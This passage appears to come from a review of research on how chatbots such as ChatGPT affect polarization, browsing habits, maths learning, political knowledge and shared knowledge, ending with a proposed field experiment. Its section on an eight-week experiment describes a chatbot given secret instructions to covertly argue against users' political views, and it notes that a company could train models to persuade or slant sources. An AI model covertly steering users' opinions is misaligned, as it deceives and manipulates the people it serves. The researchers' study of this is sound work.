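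The researchers tested other explanations mainly through falsification tests, in which they moved the launch date three weeks, six months and a year earlier. They found no polarization at these dates. Their weekly estimates also show little trend before the launch and a sudden divergence after it. These results make it less likely that a gradual trend or the midterm elections of November 8, 2022, caused the polarization.

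These checks are weaker evidence against regression to the mean, which would also produce a sudden break at the start of December because the classification period ended on December 1. Regression to the mean generally wouldn't produce false polarization at an earlier launch date unless the researchers also moved the classification period. A better test would be to classify authors using only comments from before September 2021, when the comparison data begin, and see whether the result holds.

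The comparison year is less likely to explain the decline in hostile language, because the hostility score among frequent liberal commenters fell by 0.0039 in the launch year, after rising by 0.0003 the year before. But relative to the previous year, hostility fell about three times as much among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, as among infrequent ones. If ChatGPT's polite style were responsible, hostility would more likely have fallen further among infrequent commenters. Hostile language is also only a rough measure of affective polarization, since people can write politely about a party they detest.

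### Browsing on home computers

Researchers can also compare people by how useful ChatGPT was likely to be to them. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, did this with data from Comscore, a company that records browsing on the home computers of consenting American households. By the end of 2024, 16 percent of the households had visited ChatGPT on these computers.

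Blank and colleagues measured each household's exposure to ChatGPT from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because comparing users with non-users would be misleading. For example, someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT to write applications and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT didn't cause the extra job hunting. The researchers used a language model to list five main activities for each website and judge which ones ChatGPT could perform or assist with. Wikipedia scored five out of five, and Facebook scored zero. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five, which averaged about 11 percent.

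The researchers used exposure as an instrumental variable for ChatGPT use. Among households of similar income and age in the same metropolitan area, those with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew about 4 percent more between 2022 and 2024. If exposure affected leisure browsing only through ChatGPT, dividing exposure's effect on browsing by its effect on ChatGPT use gives the effect of ChatGPT use on browsing.

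The study's coefficients imply that using ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing time by about 4.5 (their ratio, 0.029/0.019, is about 1.5, and the study measures browsing time in logarithms). The share of browsing time on search sites fell by 18 percentage points and the share on news sites by 4 points. Time on productive sites, such as those for education, shopping and job searches, didn't change significantly. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and that people spent the saved time on leisure.

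These estimates are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for leisure browsing runs from a rise of about 11 percent to an 18-fold increase. For productive sites, it runs from a fall of about 60 percent to almost a tripling, so the data can't show that time on these sites stayed the same.

The method fails if exposure in 2021 predicts later changes in browsing for any reason other than ChatGPT use. For example, a teenager studying from home during the pandemic may have spent hours on Quizlet, a study site with a high exposure score. By 2024 the teenager may have left school and had more time for games, regardless of ChatGPT. The researchers adjust for the age of the head of the household and the broad categories of websites the household visited, but neither adjustment would fully capture such a change.

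Google's AI Overviews could also violate the assumption, because they affect people who look up information even if they never open ChatGPT. The data also leave out phones, so if exposed households used ChatGPT more on their phones too, dividing by use on home computers alone would exaggerate the effect.

Even a small problem of this kind would matter, because dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error by more than 50. If a third of the relationship between exposure and leisure browsing had another cause, the estimate would fall from a 4.5-fold increase to a 2.7-fold one. In its favour, the study found no significant relationship between exposure and changes in browsing during the year before ChatGPT's launch. But one year is a short time in which to see children leave school or pandemic habits fade.

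The fall in news browsing is the result most relevant to people's ability to form accurate beliefs. But like the fall in visits to Wikipedia, it doesn't show that people became less informed, because some may have replaced a poor news site with a better source.

### Word problems and graphs

A study of mathematics students by Rismanchian and others comes closer to measuring knowledge. It compares word problems, which were easy to give to a chatbot, with graphing problems, which were harder. FutureEd, an American education think tank, reports that after ChatGPT's release students solved more word problems correctly when unsupervised but fewer in supervised exams. In the exams, the share they got right fell to about 60 percent, a drop of roughly 25 percent in the odds of a correct answer, which implies an earlier share of about 67 percent.

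Performance on graphing problems didn't decline. A general loss of mathematical ability, for instance from school closures during the pandemic, should have affected both graphing and word problems. The difference makes it more plausible that students practised word problems less because a chatbot could solve them. The unsupervised scores alone would have suggested that students were improving.

The researchers couldn't see who used AI, and word problems also require reading. If students' reading had worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, their scores on word problems would have fallen but their graphing scores would not. Comparing word problems of equal length and difficulty, only some of which the chatbots of the time could solve, would help distinguish the effect of AI use from that of weaker reading.

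## Randomized experiments and effects on a whole society

When researchers randomly assign access to an AI system, they do not need to find a comparable country, language or year. This removes most of the doubts that remain about studies of ChatGPT's launch. But experiments usually cover a few thousand people for minutes or weeks, and estimating an effect on a whole society from their results requires further assumptions.

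### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's political views in a single conversation. In most of them, researchers pay participants to discuss a topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups for another eight weeks.

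In the first group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, and only where it fitted naturally, such as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. The second and third groups used the same chatbot without these instructions, but at the end, members of the third group also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

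| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in views, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Change in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The covert effect is statistically significant in the preregistered one-sided test, but it would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

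One reason for the small effect is that many people never encountered the arguments. After five weeks, basic income had come up for only about a third of the covert group. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to every participant's home page, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. Only 44 percent had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

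Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Among people who took the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who saw such an argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but their views did not change more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

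Timing also exaggerates the contrast. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10. These people weren't randomly selected, but the higher figure suggests the effect had partly worn off in the others.

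In a typical survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group has the persuasive conversation. The measured effect can be correct for that group and still be ten times the effect in ordinary use, where fewer people have such conversations.

Even this experiment probably produced more exposure than ordinary use would. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, and the researchers chose a subject that comes up easily and on which few people have firm views. But a company could also train a model to be persuasive or slant its sources, which might work better than changing its instructions, though the company would risk losing customers. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

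### Chatbots, search engines and political knowledge

There is no right answer on basic income, so the experiment can't show whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues tested beliefs about facts in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

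The researchers then ran randomized trials with 2,858 other people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They researched two of these subjects, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated all the claims again. The two subjects they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

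Doing research made people agree more with true claims and less with false ones. The gap in agreement widened by 0.26 in the statistical model's units, or roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. This effect differed by only 0.02 between chatbots and search engines, and chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner than search engine users. In another trial with 1,711 people, a chatbot instructed to persuade users or agree with them had about the same effect on knowledge as one without those instructions.

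This is good evidence that the chatbots informed people, but weaker evidence that they did so exactly as well as search engines. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have taught people anywhere from about a third less to about half more than search engines did. Luettgau and colleagues point out that this interval contains the whole range of differences they had defined as negligible. The usual rule for showing equivalence requires the interval to lie entirely within that range.

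Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. Participants who used ChatGPT learned more than those who had no help and about as much as those who used Google.

If the choice of tool matters so little, AI may affect political knowledge mainly by changing how often people look things up. Suppose 20 percent of people research a subject, all with a search engine. Chatbots then replace search and raise the share to 25 percent. By the British estimates, the additional 5 percent doing research would raise the population's average knowledge by 0.013 (0.05 × 0.26), while switching the original 20 percent to chatbots would raise it by 0.004 (0.2 × 0.02). If chatbots instead made people feel they already knew enough to skip research, average knowledge could fall even if every chatbot answer was as good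 as a search. The trials can't show whether chatbots lead people to do more or less research, because everyone in them was told to do it.

The products have also changed. The chatbots in the British trials couldn't search the web, and the trials compared them with search without AI. Many Google results now begin with an AI Overview.

### A chatbot that already knows the answer

People also learn from each other. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) put a chatbot into small online networks around the time of the 2024 US presidential election. The 1,265 participants rated how strongly they believed statements on subjects such as inflation and immigration, saw three other responses, and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment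 group, one came from a chatbot that adapted its argument to the participant's preferred news sources and style.

On a five-point scale, participants moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the chatbot and 0.10 points without it. But the researchers had told the chatbot whether each statement was true. The experiment shows that people listen to a well-informed chatbot, but a chatbot given the wrong answers might have been just as convincing.

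Participants also chose three accounts to follow. Proma and colleagues report that the treatment group chose more accurate people, who were on average 1.55 points from the truth instead of 2.02. To make the comparison fair, the researchers excluded one account per participant: the chatbot if the participant followed it, and otherwise the most accurate person the participant followed. This adjustment favours the treatment group.

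Suppose three people are 1, 2 and 3 points from the truth. A control participant who follows all three scores 2.5, because the most accurate one doesn't count. A treatment participant who follows the chatbot and two of the three at random scores 2 on average, because both people count. This could explain some or all of the reported difference, so the change in beliefs is the more reliable result.

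### From individuals to a society

An argument from experiments like these to an effect on a whole society usually rests on four premises:

1. People choose to use the system as they did in the experiment.
2. The effects last.
3. The effects on individuals add up.
4. People who don't use the system are unaffected.

If all four are true, the effect on society is the effect on each user times the share of people who use the system in that way.

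### Do people use chatbots this way?

People rarely ask a chatbot to debate politics with them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, six weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

These figures don't contradict the British survey, because they are shares of conversations and the survey measured a share of people. If someone has 200 conversations with a chatbot before an election and one is about the candidates, that is only 0.5 percent of their conversations, but the survey would still count them as a person who asked a chatbot about the candidates.

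People mostly bring politics to chatbots for practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requests for information, writing and work on documents made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. The trials of political knowledge therefore resemble ordinary use more closely than experiments in which a chatbot tries to persuade people or the policy discussions in DeliberationBench do.

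In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of behaviour. They think most people will continue to follow little political news, and that large, lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. They expect larger effects where AI makes propaganda and surveillance affordable for groups with few resources, or where a government controls what the models say.

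The covert experiment supports this view, although Velez co-wrote both papers. The argument is strongest for persuasion, which people can avoid by changing the subject, and weaker for factual answers that appear by default. Someone who looks up a voting deadline on Google may see an AI Overview without changing any habits, and reading a wrong date there even once could do harm.

### Do the effects last?

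The persuasive effect of chatbots fades, but not always completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In the one with a follow-up, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

Velez and colleagues found a similar decline in a pilot study. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or argued that social media is good for mental health, and kept measuring participants' views until the end of the main experiment. The one-sided version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine weeks, when the effect was no longer statistically significant.

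Fading limits how much repeated conversations can achieve. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each equally effective, and 40 percent of any effect survives from one month to the next. The total effect then approaches

1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times that of a single conversation, even after many years.

Less is known about how long people remember what a chatbot taught them. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that ran the British trials, tested participants' knowledge right after they did their research. Its summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, leaves long-term effects to future studies.

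Some effects may also persist or grow. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. Only 442 people answered the last survey, so it is uncertain whether the effect grew, but it hadn't vanished.

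### Do the effects add up?

Effects on individuals can cancel out. In the covert experiment, the chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. Opponents moved towards supporting it by 0.057 standard deviations, and supporters moved away by 0.022. There were almost twice as many supporters, so the average opinion of all participants shifted by less than 0.01. If a whole country used this chatbot, the main effect would be to bring the two sides slightly closer together.

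AI systems can also learn from beliefs they have already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this feedback. Each person starts with an independent estimate of some quantity and then repeatedly averages the estimates of the people they listen to. An AI system learns from everyone's current estimates and produces its own, which people then also take into account. The best possible answer is the plain average of all the original estimates.

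For example, suppose 80 people in one community estimate a quantity at 10 on average, and 20 people in another estimate it at 20 on average. The best answer is 12, the average of all 100 estimates. If 95 percent of the AI system's training data comes from the larger community, its first answer is 10.5. People move towards that answer, the next version of the system learns from their new beliefs, and the smaller community's information counts for less than it should.

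A developer could try to correct this by giving the smaller community more weight. But the right weights depend on who listens to whom and who uses AI, which the developer doesn't know exactly. The researchers prove that if the system updates too quickly, almost no choice of weights makes beliefs more accurate than they would be without AI under all plausible conditions. In the model, separate systems for separate communities or topics reliably improve accuracy, and replacing them with one global system makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

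These results are theoretical, and they assume that people average opinions mechanically and receive no new evidence after the start. But they identify an effect that ordinary experiments leave out, which is that a chatbot used by 300 million people might influence what the next version learns. Giving it to 3,000 people has almost no such influence.

### Does access affect people without it?

A randomized trial compares people with and without access to AI, so it misses any effect that reaches both groups. It would miss the loss of shared knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of AI advice, in which people with good personal advice study less and so add less to what everyone knows.

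In the model, shared knowledge is measured by its precision, K, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error in what the community believes. Each period, people's learning adds an amount E to the precision. The world then changes, which adds an amount D to the variance:

1 / K next period = 1 / (K + E) + D

If K = 1, E = 1 and D = 0.5, the right side is 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so shared knowledge stays constant. If AI advice then halves what people contribute, so that E = 0.5, shared knowledge falls to 0.86 in the next period, then to 0.81, and eventually settles at 0.78. In the full model it would fall further, because learning is less rewarding when there is less shared knowledge to build on.

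In a trial during this decline, people with and without AI would draw on the same shrinking stock of knowledge, so the difference between the two groups' results would not include the loss.

How far the stock of shared knowledge falls depends on how strongly people cut their effort to learn. Acemoglu and colleagues show that total collapse can be a stable outcome only if a 1 percent fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by more than 4 percent. If people respond less strongly, more accurate advice still reduces shared knowledge, but the stock settles above zero.

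Nobody knows which side of this line people are on. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) criticizes the model for depending on a quantity that its creators didn't estimate. It also argues that people may use the time they save to produce other knowledge, and that the discussions missing from Stack Overflow may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages.

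The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives a small example of how one person's access to AI affects other people. When participants who gave up AI for two weeks described how their social lives had changed, about 8 percent mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. The friends and colleagues they asked were not in the study, but the study changed what they talked about and perhaps what they learned.

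### How many people an experiment needs

Even if all four premises held, an effect could be too small to detect. Researchers usually aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect (80 percent power). For two equal groups and an effect of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Effect in standard deviations | Example | People per group |
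|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One overt conversation | 121 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of covert argument | 13,600 |
| 0.0034 | The same, with a tenth of the exposure | 1,360,000 |

Because the formula squares the effect, reducing exposure to a tenth multiplies the required sample by 100. The last row may be the most realistic for an attempt to influence a whole country, because most people wouldn't use that particular chatbot or give it a chance to influence them.

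Surveying people before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. Velez and colleagues adjusted for up to six earlier measurements of each person's views, which brought the standard error down to 0.018 with only 2,566 people. For 80 percent power, the standard error would have to be about 0.012 (0.034/2.8), which would take 2.2 times as many people, or about 2,800 per group instead of 13,600. The reduction would probably be smaller for a quiz on current events, because past scores predict new ones less well than past opinions predict present opinions.

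Randomizing whole regions has the opposite effect, because the answers of people in the same region are somewhat alike. If researchers interview m people per region and a share ρ of the variation in answers lies between regions, they must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 500 people per region and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 6, so detecting an effect of 0.034 takes about 81,000 people in 163 regions per group. Even with unlimited interviews in each region, the study would need at least 136 regions per group. For an effect of 0.0034, it would need at least 13,600 regions per group, but the United States has only a little over 3,000 counties. Earlier surveys of the same regions would reduce these figures too, but not by enough to make the smallest effect detectable.

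### A study that researchers could run

A realistic study would aim to detect effects of about 0.05 standard deviations on factual knowledge, and would also measure effects on people without access to the AI. It would need the cooperation of a company about to release an AI feature, such as an assistant that answers questions about the news. Companies and publishers already run randomized trials of this size. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomized AI answers among 37,561 readers of the *Washington Post*, and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment linked a randomized quiz to reading records.

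The company would choose 200 towns or counties and randomly split them into two groups of 100. It would give the feature immediately to a random 75 percent of its users in each place in the first group, and to a random 25 percent in each place in the second. The remaining users would get it six months later. These percentages must apply to all the company's users in each place, not just those in the study, because 50 participants in a town of 100,000 are too few to affect anyone else.

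Researchers would recruit 12,500 users, aiming to keep 50 from each place to the end. If 80 percent stayed, about the same share as in the covert experiment, 10,000 would remain. Participants would take two surveys before the release and three afterwards, at one, three and six months. At $10 per survey, paying them would cost at most $625,000.

Each survey would include 20 factual questions to answer from memory. Many would cover events since the previous survey, so earlier knowledge wouldn't be enough. Participants would also state their confidence in each answer so that the researchers could calculate Brier scores. For five further questions, participants could look up the answers, which would separate what they know from what they can find out. To measure error correction, the researchers would ask about a few false reports both before and after officials or newspapers corrected them.

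With participants' consent, software on their phones and computers would record which AI systems they used, what subjects they asked about, and whether they opened the sources cited in the answers. Without this log, a finding of no effect would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the AI answers were no better than other sources or that hardly any participants asked about the subjects in the quiz.

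The log would also show how many people in the waiting group used a competing chatbot instead. Zhao and colleagues blocked more than thirty AI assistants to prevent this, which is practical for two weeks but not for six months. For a smaller comparison with AI-free search, researchers could use the method from *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a field experiment that compared ChatGPT with Google. It asked the Google group to add "-ai" to every search to remove AI Overviews, and checked screenshots to see whether they had.

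The main analysis would compare people with and without early access in the same places, whether or not they used the feature. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at 0.6, the study would have 80 percent power to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. On a 20-question quiz with a standard deviation of 4 questions, that is a fifth of a question.

A second analysis would compare only people still waiting for the feature. If those in places where 75 percent had it knew more or less than those in places where 25 percent had it, access had affected people who didn't have it. This comparison is less precise and could detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations, assuming 1 percent of the variation lies between places. It would miss effects that reach every place equally, such as a national newspaper losing income.

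The same data would help fill the gap that Kallel and El Louadi identified. Researchers could compare how much people read, asked other people and posted in public, with and without early access. This would let them estimate how much people reduce their own efforts to learn when an AI system makes those efforts less necessary.
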